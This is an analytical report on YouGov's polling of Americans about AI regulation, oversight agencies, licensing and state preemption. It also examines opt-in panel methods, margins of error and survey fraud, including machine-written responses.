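# YouGov's US polling on AI regulation, oversight agencies and trust in AI companies

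## How does YouGov poll Americans about AI, and how exact are the results?

YouGov is a polling and market research company that began running online surveys in the United Kingdom in 2000 and in the United States in 2006. Since 2023 it has asked Americans, in many different wordings, whether government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI), which part of government should do it, and whether AI companies deserve trust. The results are usually reported as a single percentage. In spring 2026, for instance, 75% of adult citizens wanted AI to be more regulated. How much readers can conclude from such a figure depends on who wrote the question, how YouGov found the respondents, and how many there were.

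### Who asks, and what gets published

Some of the surveys are YouGov's own, run by its editorial staff. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company's account of its US practice, the staff aim for neutral questions and publish dates, sample sizes and margins of error with the results. YouGov also asks three or four topical questions on most weekdays, according to its *Daily results*. Website visitors can answer these too and watch a live tally, but YouGov excludes their answers from the final figures. It adjusts those figures only for age, gender, race, education and party. It adjusts its full surveys for more factors, so a daily result and a full survey may differ a little for that reason alone.

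YouGov runs other polls with news organisations, chiefly The Economist and CBS News, whose journalists contribute to the questions. For a typical Economist poll of 1,500 citizens, YouGov (2022) released the toplines (results for all respondents) and the crosstabs (tables that break a result down by party, age and so on) for every question. CBS News publishes its results in instalments. From a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) released three AI questions, numbered 29 to 31, with a footnote saying it was holding other questions for later release.

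YouGov also runs commissioned polls, which an outside group pays for and usually helps write. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, has commissioned several. YouGov says the client decides whether to publish the results and how much to publish, so a client can release only the results it likes.

YouGov's own published surveys are not complete either. The two that matter most for tracking opinion on regulation are YouGov (2024), which polled 1,043 adult citizens on March 19–21, 2024, and YouGov (2026), which polled 1,099 from March 31 to April 2, 2026. Both were part of longer questionnaires, with 64 questions unreported in 2024 and 55 in 2026. The missing questions may have had nothing to do with AI, but an earlier question can affect the answer to a later one, and outsiders cannot check for that here. The published questions also differ between the two surveys, since the 2024 list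 opens with regulation of the technology industry as a whole, while the 2026 question on regulating AI follows six others about people's feelings towards AI, its effects and their trust in it.

The 2026 survey's length is another worry, because it had 30 published questions, several of them long grids, on top of the 55 unpublished ones. YouGov designs most surveys to take under 20 minutes. If this one took under 20 minutes and everyone got every question, respondents had at most about 14 seconds per question on average.

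### From the panel to the sample

YouGov surveys an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take online polls, rather than telephoning people at random. Any adult living in the US can join, and YouGov recruits members through advertising and partner websites. The pay is small. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) reported that members earned 500 to 1,000 points for a short survey and needed 25,000 points for a $15 gift card, which works out to 25 to 50 short surveys.

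YouGov's panel members cannot choose which surveys they take. Stephan Shakespeare (2026), YouGov's co-founder and chief executive, explains in *Reality Report* that YouGov chooses whom to invite, and its software then sends each person who accepts to the open survey that most needs someone of that description. This matters for polling on AI, because a poll that anyone could join would attract many people who are enthusiastic or alarmed about it.

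For the 2024 survey, YouGov used sample matching, which starts from a full listing of the target population or a high-quality survey that stands in for one (YouGov, 2026). YouGov drew a random sample of people from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau, balanced by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. For each person in that sample, YouGov looked for a panel member with similar traits to survey instead. The 2026 methods note is vaguer. It states that YouGov selected respondents from the panel "to be representative of adult U.S. citizens" but does not mention matching. It is hard to tell whether the procedure changed or only the description did.

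Matching never works perfectly, so the last step is weighting: counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. In 2026 YouGov weighted on gender, age, race, education, region, past presidential vote, turnout in 2020, party identification and voter registration. The weights ranged from 0.05 to 5, where a respondent with a weight of 1 counts as one person.

The raw sample for the 2024 survey included 125 people under 30 (about 12%), while the 2026 sample included 283 (about 26%). People under 30 make up roughly a fifth of American adults, so YouGov had to weight young respondents up in the first survey and down in the second. The party targets also changed, from 33% Democratic and 31% Republican to 31% Democratic and 33% Republican. That change matters little, shifting the overall result by less than half a point on a question where the parties differ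 by 20 points.

YouGov's own two surveys covered adult US citizens, while the CBS News poll covered all US adults.

### Working out the margin of error

The margin of error is the range, in percentage points, within which sampling chance alone would usually keep a result. "Usually" means in 95 samples out of 100. CBS News prints the formula:

margin = 100 × √((1 + CV²) / n)

Here *n* is the number of interviews and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Uneven weights reduce precision, because a sample in which a few people have large weights behaves like a smaller one.

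In the 2026 survey, the weights had a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.809. Weighting therefore multiplied the variance by 1 + 0.809², or 1.65, so the 1,099 interviews gave about as much precision as 664 equally weighted ones. The formula, which rounds a multiplier of 0.98 up to 1, then gives a margin of error of ±3.9 points. The exact multiplier gives ±3.8 points, which is the margin YouGov reports. Without weighting, the margin would have been ±3.0 points.

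That figure applies to the whole sample. YouGov does not print margins of error for the parties, but readers can estimate them by assuming the weights vary about as much within each party as overall.

| Group, 2026 survey | Interviews | Worth about | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adult citizens | 1,099 | 664 | ±3.8 |
| Independents | 428 | 259 | ±6.1 |
| Democrats | 362 | 219 | ±6.6 |
| Republicans | 309 | 187 | ±7.2 |

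A gap between two parties is less certain than either party's figure, because both figures can be off, and in opposite directions. The combined margin of error is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which for Democrats and Republicans is almost ±10 points. The nine-point gap between the 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans who said they were concerned about advances in AI falls just within that margin, so it could be due to chance. The 15-point gap on feeling skeptical, 45% to 30%, is unlikely to be. The CBS News poll has nearly twice the sample, so it can detect party gaps of about seven points.

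The same calculation applies to changes over time. A result near 50% among all respondents has to move by about five and a half points between the 2024 and 2026 surveys before chance is an unlikely explanation, and a result for Republicans alone has to move by about ten. A few differences will still exceed these thresholds by chance, and make headlines, because there are 30 questions and a dozen or more columns in each crosstab.

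### The dispute over opt-in panels

The margin of error treats YouGov's respondents as a random sample, which they are not, so it leaves out any error from the way they were selected. CBS News notes under its formula that the margin excludes "potential selection bias in panel participation". Weighting corrects only for imbalances in the traits YouGov weights by. Those traits don't include comfort with technology, which matters for polls about AI. People who take surveys on their phones for points might be more at ease with AI than other people of the same age, education and party, or more tired of it, and the weights would not correct for either difference.

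The best-known criticism is that some respondents do not answer honestly. In December 2023, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that when Pew asked 5,140 members of its own panel the same question in the same words, 3% of those under 30 agreed. Pew recruits its panel by mail from randomly chosen addresses. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults said abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's.

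Pew blames "bogus respondents", who click through quickly to collect the reward and often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps to get past screening questions. In an earlier test, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which almost no one has. Among those under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of those who gave their ethnicity as Hispanic.

This kind of error distorts rare views more than common ones. If 5% of a sample ticks the agreeable option whatever the question, a view that 3% of people hold shows up at about 8%, while a view that 75% hold shows up at about 76%. Results showing large majorities for regulation are therefore fairly safe, but those showing small minorities are not, especially among young people. In the 2026 survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they trusted AI "a great deal" to make ethical decisions, while the share among those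 over 65 rounded to zero. Young people may really be more trusting, but Pew warns about this pattern, in which a rare opinion is concentrated among adults under 30.

YouGov's chief scientist, the Stanford political scientist Douglas Rivers, conceded to Undark that the survey team had relaxed its standards for people under 30 to get enough of them, and that about half of that group should have been thrown out. YouGov has since tightened its rules. Rivers defended the method itself, arguing that almost everyone a random poll contacts now refuses (he put a good response rate at 2%), so contacting people at random does little to guarantee that those who respond are a random sample. He also said that YouGov's election forecasts have been as good as anyone's.

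Sides (2024) noted in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* that opt-in polls were more accurate than random-sample polls in the 2020 presidential election, and ranked YouGov among the better opt-in pollsters. Pew itself accepts that opt-in polls can predict elections about as well as other polls.

YouGov's accuracy in elections is weaker evidence for its AI polls than for its election polls. YouGov weights its samples to past vote, which is very close to what an election poll tries to predict. It has no comparable benchmark for opinions on AI, and no later result to check those polls against. The pollster Gary Langer, who uses only random samples, made a similar complaint to Undark when he called pre-election polls "the flea on the elephant" of opinion research.

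YouGov had a similar failure after the Holocaust question. In 2026 it apologised for a 2024 British survey that had shown a rise in churchgoing, especially among the young. Staff had not properly applied some of the available checks, so fraudulent respondents moved the key result by a few points. The research team rechecked the data when the survey first drew attention, but missed the problem. The survey's unusual quotas for young people by ethnicity made it more exposed to fraud than a general poll, but it dates from the same year as YouGov's first big survey on AI regulation.

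### Answers written by machines

Since late 2025 the argument has turned to whether AI is answering the surveys. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that takes surveys on its own. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human, according to the abstract carried by the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

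Such a program can pass, but that does not mean many are in use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study of 13 survey suppliers. At 12 of them, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses looked machine-written. At the other, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the share was 16% of 400, but the suspect answers were so poor that the researchers attributed them to older scripted bots. Real chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey scored better than humans on nearly every measure of quality. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector. Westwood declined to take part, and objects that outsiders cannot test the tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by a separate team, applied its own detection tests to seven platforms and also found large differences between them, so an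 industry average is a poor guide to any one panel.

YouGov reports a fraud rate of 0.6% for its own panel and as much as 16% for others, based on its own comparison of 12 suppliers in November 2025. If that is right, fraud could shift a topline by no more than 0.6 points, far less than sampling chance does. David Dutwin helps run a competing random-sample panel at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, so he also has a commercial interest. In *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research*, Dutwin (2026) cites an industry estimate that 40% of opt-in interviews in 2025 were probably fraudulent, most of them done by people in click farms. He adds that neither YouGov nor its rivals have published rigorous evidence that their safeguards work.

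Estimates of 40% for a whole industry and 0.6% for a single firm could both be true. But YouGov relies partly on software that looks for AI-written text in open-ended answers, and every published question in its 2024 and 2026 surveys was multiple choice. For those questions, the company has to identify impostors by their device, location, response speed and past behaviour.

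## Do Americans want AI regulated more, and has that changed since 2023?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI than there is now. A little over half said so when YouGov asked in February 2023, and nearly three-quarters did by September 2024. It is harder to tell whether support has grown since then, because few people answered the question in 2025 and YouGov presented it differently in spring 2026.

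YouGov has asked about AI regulation in two ways that are easy to confuse. It sometimes asks how heavily the government should regulate AI, but more often asks whether AI should be more or less regulated than it is now. By coincidence, both questions have produced a headline figure of 72%, sixteen months apart.

### How much regulation: the May 2023 poll

YouGov (2023) ran an Economist poll on May 20–23, 2023, that asked 1,500 Americans how much the government should regulate AI. TechNewsLit (2023) reported that 35% said heavily, 37% said somewhat, 8% said AI should "not be regulated by government at all" and 21% were unsure.

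Overall, 72% wanted heavy or some regulation, including 79% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans, according to the nonprofit Voice of the People's poll collection *Artificial Intelligence*. Since the overall figure is lower than either party's, support among independents must have been lower still, probably around 65%.

Two of the three answers favoured regulation, and respondents could not say that the existing rules were about right. Someone content with those rules would probably have picked "somewhat regulated", and so might someone who wanted slightly fewer. The poll is good evidence that few Americans wanted the government to leave AI unregulated, but it can't show how many thought the existing rules were too weak.

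### More or less regulation: 2023 to 2026

YouGov's first question about whether AI should be regulated more or less was part of *Regulation of Industries* (2023), a survey covering 44 industries. Each respondent rated about 20 of them, chosen at random, so only 874 of the 2,000 respondents rated AI. The question was "Overall, do you think the following industry should. . . ?", and the answers ranged from "be much more regulated" to "be much less regulated", with "have no change in regulation" in the middle.

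YouGov asked again in *Regulation of Industries* (2024), which covered 40 industries, and in *Industry regulation* (2025), which covered 42. In spring 2026 it asked about AI on its own, in *AI* (2026): "Overall, do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) should be. . . ?" The five-point answer scale stayed the same.

| Interviews | Rated AI | Much more | Somewhat more | More, total | No change | Less | Not sure |
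|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 3–10, 2023 | 874 | 33% | 25% | 57% | 16% | 10% | 16% |
| Sept 9–12, 2024 | 1,124 | 49% | 23% | 72% | 8% | 5% | 14% |
| Aug 25–27, 2025 | 512 | 50% | 21% | 71% | 8% | 7% | 14% |
| Mar 31–Apr 2, 2026 (AI alone) | 1,099 | 48% | 27% | 75% | 9% | 4% | 11% |

The total for 2023 is 57% rather than 58% because YouGov added the shares before rounding them.

The rise in support for more AI regulation between 2023 and 2024 is the most reliable result here. YouGov (2024) found a 15-point increase using identical wording, and chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about five points. It also found that views on regulating most other industries barely changed. If the 2024 sample had been more favorable to regulation in general, or more likely to choose the top answer option, support would have risen for those industries too.

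Support for more regulation also shifted for a few other industries, falling 11 points for professional sports and rising 8 for grocery. There is no obvious reason for Americans to have changed their minds so much about regulating sports, so YouGov's samples may differ from one another by more than the margins of error imply. AI still had the largest shift on the list, and it overtook the pharmaceutical industry to rank first.

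The increase was in the share of Americans who want AI "much more regulated", which rose from 33% to 49%. The share wanting it "somewhat more regulated" fell by two points, and the shares wanting no change and less regulation each halved. Support for more regulation rose in every age group, which a fluke in one part of the sample would not produce. It rose from 48% to 67% among people under 30, from 66% to 73% among those aged 45 to 64, and from 63% to 79% among those 65 and over.

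It is unclear when the change happened. YouGov asked the question in February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old, and did not ask it again for 19 months. Support could have risen quickly that spring or gradually over the whole period. The 72% from May 2023 can't fill the gap because it comes from a different question. Including it would make support appear to have jumped 15 points in three months and then stopped rising.

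The trend after September 2024 is less clear. The August 2025 result of 71% looks like no change, but it comes from 512 people whose responses were weighted so unevenly that the sample is only about as precise as 257 equally weighted interviews. The margin of error is roughly six points either way, so a modest rise or fall could have gone undetected.

The spring 2026 result is more precise but less comparable with earlier ones. Respondents in the earlier surveys rated AI alongside industries such as dairy, fashion and restaurants, and AI may have looked more in need of rules by comparison. In 2026 they rated it by itself, after six other questions about AI, which could also have increased support for regulation. The published tables don't show which setting had the larger effect. The differences between the 75% in 2026 and the 2024 and 2025 results could be due to chance anyway, so the surveys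 show that support remained high, but not that it rose by four points in a year.

Answers to questions about direction are also harder to compare over time because "more" means more than at present. A person whose views stay fixed can move from "no change" to "more" if the government drops some of its rules, and in the other direction if it adds some. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most respondents probably weren't following this closely, but the rules they were asked to compare against did change somewhat.

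### The 58% that does not belong in the series

*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a YouGov survey published in March 2024, between the first two surveys in the table, opens with a question about regulating "the technology industry". In response, 58% wanted more regulation (20% much more and 38% somewhat more). Given the survey's title, this figure could easily be mistaken for support for more AI regulation.

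YouGov's industry lists show how much the substitution matters. In September 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, while 53% in the same poll wanted more regulation of technology. The strongest answer drew 49% for AI and 23% for technology. Including the March figure in the AI series would make opinion appear flat for a year after February 2023 and then jump 14 points in six months, but there is no evidence of such a sudden change in mid-2024.

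The share of Americans who want more regulation of the technology industry also rose, from 49% in February 2023 to 53% in September 2024 and 60% in August 2025. Support for regulating AI may therefore partly reflect a broader wariness of technology companies. That can't be the main explanation, because between February 2023 and September 2024 support for more regulation rose by 15 points for AI and only four for the technology industry.

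### Democrats, Republicans and independents

In February 2023 Republicans and Democrats barely differed on AI, though Republicans were slightly more likely to want it "much more regulated". The table shows the share of each party wanting any increase in regulation, with the share wanting "much more" in brackets.

| Interviews | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | 63% (32%) | 53% (32%) | 57% (35%) |
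| Sept 2024 | 80% (61%) | 70% (48%) | 65% (37%) |
| Aug 2025 | 76% (55%) | 72% (52%) | 67% (44%) |
| Spring 2026 (AI alone) | 83% (57%) | 70% (43%) | 77% (48%) |

Democrats account for much of the early rise. The share of Democrats who wanted much more regulation nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024. That share also rose substantially among independents but barely changed among Republicans. By September 2024, during the presidential campaign, Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart on wanting much more regulation.

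By spring 2026 the two parties were nine points apart, mostly because Republican support for more regulation had risen 12 points since September 2024. That rise is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and the change in the question's setting may account for some of it. In the August 2025 survey, which kept the old setting, Republican support was up only two points, but the sample for this question included just 147 Republicans. The change of president could also have contributed, since a Republican administration would be doing the regulating in 2026. So could growing unease about AI, and these tables can't distinguish between the two explanations.

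Republicans support regulating AI more, but they do not feel the same way about regulation in general. In August 2025, 67% of them wanted more regulation of AI, compared with 31% for oil and gas and 30% for firearms. In the same survey, 45% of all respondents thought Trump wanted to reduce government regulation, while 28% thought he wanted to increase it.

Independents were the least likely to want more regulation in 2026, partly because more of them had no opinion. Sixteen percent were unsure, compared with 10% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats. Among people with an opinion, about 87% of Democrats, 86% of Republicans and 83% of independents wanted more regulation, which narrows the gap between Republicans and independents from seven points to about two. Only 5% of independents wanted less regulation, close to the 4% of Democrats and 2% of Republicans who did.

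Results for smaller groups are less reliable. In spring 2026, 30% of Black respondents and 51% of white respondents wanted much more regulation, but there were only 141 Black respondents. In February 2023 the order was reversed, with 40% of Black respondents and 31% of white respondents wanting much more.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers an Economist poll of September 18–21, 2026, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is much wider than the nine-point gap in spring on whether AI should be "much more regulated". The parties may have drawn apart over the summer, or many Republicans may want firmer rules for AI without thinking it especially dangerous, as people might for airlines or banks. Choosing between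 these explanations would take a poll that put both questions to the same people.

### From "more regulation" to particular rules

A respondent who wants AI "more regulated" has not said what the rules should be or who should bear the cost. Pollsters often find that support falls once a proposal becomes concrete, but YouGov's results on this are mixed.

In the March 2024 survey, YouGov asked whether Congress should regulate the use of algorithms in "high-stakes decision-making", giving hiring, mortgages and health care as examples. Sixty percent were in favour, 18% were against and 22% were unsure. The proposal was the least popular of the survey's ten technology proposals, and its support was lower than the 72% who wanted more regulation of AI six months later.

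Other proposals in the same list had far more support, including some that would apply to AI systems. Of those polled, 81% supported making companies explain the algorithms they use to recommend content, and 73%, including 67% of Republicans, supported making them audit their algorithms regularly for bias and discrimination. Support for both of these specific proposals was well above the 58% who wanted more regulation of the technology industry in general.

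The wording of the proposals may explain part of the difference. The popular ones began with "requiring companies" or "requiring online platforms" and then described a duty that most people can picture. The item on high-stakes decisions began with "regulating the use of", as did one on microtargeting in political advertising, which 61% supported and 25% were unsure about. These two items had the highest shares of unsure answers on the list. "Regulating the use" of something is difficult to support or oppose without knowing what the regulation would do. The high-stakes item also mentioned only algorithms, so some respondents may not have connected it with AI.

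In spring 2026, YouGov asked who should be legally responsible when someone uses an AI system to create harmful content. This is a more demanding test of support for regulation, because legal responsibility could cost AI companies money.

| Who should be legally responsible | Libelous or defamatory content | Content encouraging self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| The company that created the system | 18% | 23% |
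| The user who prompted it | 25% | 19% |
| Both | 49% | 51% |
| Neither | 8% | 8% |

67% would hold the company at least partly responsible for defamation and 74% for content that encourages self-harm (the first and third rows combined). The 74% is about the same as the share who want more regulation. But few people would hold only the company responsible, and for defamation slightly more would hold only the user responsible.

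Neither liability question had a "not sure" option, whereas 11% chose that option on regulation in general and 30% did when YouGov asked about blocking state AI laws. People without a view had to pick an answer, and "both" is an easy one to pick, so the 67% and 74% are probably a little inflated. Still, only 8% would hold no one liable, so there would be a majority for liability even if quite a lot of respondents were guessing.

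### What other pollsters find

Other polling organisations also find majorities in favour of regulation, though usually smaller ones than YouGov's. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% of Americans think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI. Annenberg recruits its AI survey panel by probability sampling, according to its topline for February and March 2026, so the criticisms of opt-in panels don't apply to it. In August 2024 Pew, which also recruits its panel at random, asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and 58% chose not far enough. Quinnipiac University found in April 2025 that 69% thought the government was not doing enough.

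These results make it unlikely that YouGov found a majority only because of who is on its panel. They don't directly test the 75% figure, because none of these organisations asked YouGov's question.

The polls differ most on Republicans' views. In the Annenberg survey, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little. Quinnipiac's figures were 57% and 83%, as Voice of the People records. YouGov's 2026 gap was only six points, 77% to 83%. Quinnipiac asked its question three months into Trump's second term, and some Republicans who would like stricter rules for AI may have been reluctant to say that an administration they supported had done too little. Pew, which asked during Biden's presidency about what the government might do in future, found a gap of ten points.

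Wording has an even clearer effect on the size of the opposition. Rasmussen Reports interviewed 1,074 likely voters in September 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, and 64% said the government needs to regulate AI. That was three points more than in March, a change that could be chance. But 26% preferred the alternative, that the government stay out of the way and let the free market decide. In YouGov's spring survey, only 4% wanted less regulation and 9% wanted no change. Rasmussen polled likely voters and YouGov polled adult citizens, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Some people who would not ask for AI to be "less regulated" will choose the free market when a pollster presents it as a principle.

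## Who should regulate AI: a federal agency, a licensing system or the states?

In most polls, a majority favours a federal agency for AI and some government check on the most advanced models before release. More people oppose than support a federal block on state AI laws, but close to a third have no opinion. In its own surveys, YouGov has asked little about who should regulate AI. Neither its 2024 survey nor its 2026 survey has a published question about a new agency, a licence for developers or approval before release. Its results on those subjects come from a poll that an advocacy group paid for.

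### A federal agency

YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters on July 18–21, 2023, for the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) first poll. 56% supported having a federal agency regulate the use of AI, 14% opposed it and 30% were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

AIPI published the results in the announcement of its own launch, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. It described its core mission as demonstrating "that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI", and it planned to press lawmakers for a cautious approach and for rules against catastrophic risks. The announcement omits the wording and order of the questions, which AIPI left to separate toplines. The order could matter because the same survey asked whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.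 Most respondents (76%) thought it could, and anyone who had just considered that would have had a fresh reason to want an agency.

The poll's other prominent result, that 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, is weaker evidence of public support for an agency than it looks. Only 56% backed an agency, so at least 26% of the sample distrusted the executives but did not back one.

Seven weeks later the polling firm SSRS asked 1,006 adults whether they would support or oppose "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence". Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), a policy group at Vanderbilt University, reported 62% in support and 38% against, leaving nobody unsure. Support was six points higher than in AIPI's poll, and opposition was 24 points higher. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of AIPI's unsure voters would have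 opposed an agency if forced to choose. AIPI also reported that Republicans backed an agency by two to one, while in the SSRS poll they split 54% to 46%.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. Its report, *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that 74% favoured a new federal agency to enforce regulations, oversee AI development and give guidance on policy, including 68% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. In autumn 2026, a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre found that the same share of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

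| Poll | Support for an agency | What was particular to it |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI/YouGov, July 2023 | 56% | 30% were unsure |
| Vanderbilt/SSRS, Sept 2023 | 62% | No unsure answers reported |
| Maryland, Feb 2024 | 74% | Briefing and arguments came first |
| Harvard/Harris, autumn 2026 | 74% | The agency was "bipartisan" |

The pollster and the question changed each time, so we can't use these figures to separate a change in opinion from a change in method. This applies to both the apparent 18-point rise in support over seven months and the apparent lack of change over the next two and a half years.

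The Maryland survey differs in that its respondents first read a briefing and weighed arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on both sides had reviewed. The Program for Public Consultation included the benefits of AI in the briefing, such as new drugs and trillions of dollars in economic growth. Majorities found many of the arguments against regulation convincing, including that it would stifle innovation, but large majorities still favoured regulation. The 74% is therefore an estimate of what voters would think after spending an hour or so on the subject, which few of them have ever done. In the Harris poll, the word "bipartisan" may have reassured people who would dislike an agency under the other party's control.

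### Licences and approval before release

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs government approval before it builds or releases certain AI models. YouGov's 2023 poll for AIPI asked about a policy that combined a licence for any organisation producing advanced models with safety evaluations of those models and audits by independent experts. AIPI's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes international standards* reports that 64% supported the policy and 13% opposed it. Respondents couldn't judge each part separately, so the result doesn't show how many voters would support a licence by itself.

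On a simpler question in the same poll, 65% of voters supported requiring advanced models to "demonstrate they are safe" before release, and 11% opposed it. About a quarter of voters took no side on each question.

University of Maryland researchers asked about a government test for AI programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care, which they compared to the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of drugs. Support was 81% in 2024 and 79% when they repeated the question in 2025. That is steadier than any result on an agency, but the question concerned systems that screen job applicants or patients, not the general-purpose models that AIPI has in mind.

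AIPI's most quoted recent figure is from June 2026, when 68% favoured a formal review of advanced models before wide release. It should not count as a YouGov result, because AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes a sample of 1,007 likely voters "fielded over web panels" and names no polling company. By contrast, AIPI credited YouGov for its July 2023 poll and another that September (AIPI (2023)).

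Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported the 68% as simple support for a review process. AIPI had asked respondents to choose between that process and "light-touch oversight", in which companies test their own models and the government acts mainly after something goes wrong. The question was also the fifth in a row about safety testing or review. The rest of the questionnaire shows how much the answers depend on the alternative offered.

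| AIPI question, June 2026 | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose government safety testing | 59% | 23% |
| Required or voluntary review before release | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |

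The same voters favoured a ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21%. Both advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore cite the poll accurately.

The choice between required and voluntary review is more informative than the 68%, because both were real policy options. President Trump had signed an order on June 2 asking developers to submit models voluntarily. Democrats preferred a requirement by 70% to 19%, and Republicans by 62% to 24%. But the question was only about requiring companies to submit their models for review. It didn't cover whether the government could then block a model's release, which is the defining power of a licensing system.

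### Blocking state AI laws

Preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules, is the only part of this subject on which YouGov has published its own question twice. YouGov asked whether people supported or opposed the federal government stopping states from making "their own laws regulating AI". It first asked 14,928 adults in a daily question on November 26, 2025, *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), and repeated the question in the spring 2026 survey of adult citizens. The November column below is correct only if YouGov listed the answers in the same order both times, which is likely, since the share answering "not sure" was identical.

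| Answer | Nov 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 14% | 13% |
| Somewhat support | 20% | 18% |
| Somewhat oppose | 17% | 17% |
| Strongly oppose | 19% | 23% |
| Not sure | 30% | 30% |

On that reading, the public went from an almost even split, 34% to 36%, to a clear lead for opposition, 31% to 40%. A plausible cause is the executive order Trump signed in December 2025. According to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and moved to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

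The evidence that opposition rose is borderline. The four-point rise barely exceeds the margin of error for the change, which is nearly four points. The spring poll's margin was 3.8 points, and November's was probably about one because its sample was so large. The unrounded rise could also be smaller than four points, since each total adds two rounded figures.

Unlike the November poll, the spring poll excluded non-citizens, who make up roughly 8% of US adults, but this explains little of the difference. Even if no non-citizens had opposed blocking state laws, including them would have lowered the spring figure only from 40% to about 37%, and some surely did oppose it. The surrounding questions are a more plausible source of error. In November the question ran with a few unrelated daily questions, but in spring it came right after the one on which 75% said they wanted AI more regulated. People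 who had just asked for more rules may have been less willing to let the federal government block state ones.

In YouGov's spring survey, the party divide was well outside the margin of error. Republicans supported blocking state laws by 43% to 28%, while Democrats opposed it by 50% to 21% and independents by 40% to 29%. Graduates opposed it by 50% to 27%, while people without a degree split 34% to 32%, with another third unsure.

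Since 77% of Republicans wanted more regulation and 43% supported the block, at least 20% must have held both views. The two views are compatible if those Republicans want the federal government to make the rules. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked which level of government should take the lead, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% the states and 33% neither. Among both Republicans and Democrats, 15% chose the states.

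AIPI's June 2026 poll included a middle option that YouGov's question lacks. Half of likely voters said states should be able to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. Another 20% would let states set their own rules without that condition, and 16% would not let them regulate at all. YouGov's question does not mention whether a federal law would replace state ones, so people in the largest group have no accurate answer to choose. This may be one reason so many people told YouGov they were unsure.

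### The same issue in sponsors' words

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against preemption, got very different results when it polled YouGov's panel. In June 2025 it had YouGov ask 763 people who voted in 2024 about "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) reported that 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. The Senate later rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. When the idea returned in November, the institute asked about Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill" to block state regulation. *Poll* (Institute for Family Studies) reported that 57% opposed this and 19% supported it.

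YouGov's daily question the same month found 36% opposed and 34% in support. The institute polled voters and YouGov polled all adults, but this explains little of the gap between their results, since Trump and Harris voters together opposed blocking state laws by only about 41% to 32% in YouGov's spring survey. Trump voters account for much of the difference. They opposed the military-bill provision by 43% to 25%, but in spring they supported blocking state laws by 43% to 29%. Some may have changed their minds after Trump's order, though that can't explain the overall gap in November.

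The institute's two questions contain no arguments or loaded adjectives and describe proposals that were before Congress, so they aren't leading in the usual sense. But respondents may have objected to the ten-year term, or to attaching a technology rule to a military budget, whatever they thought of the rule itself. The institute measured opinion of two particular bills and presented the results as opposition to preemption in general. It counted as further evidence a September 2025 poll that asked voters whether Congress should put first making chatbots safer for children or helping the AI industry, with preemption as an example of such help. Voters chose child safety by nine to one, which is very little evidence of their views on preemption.

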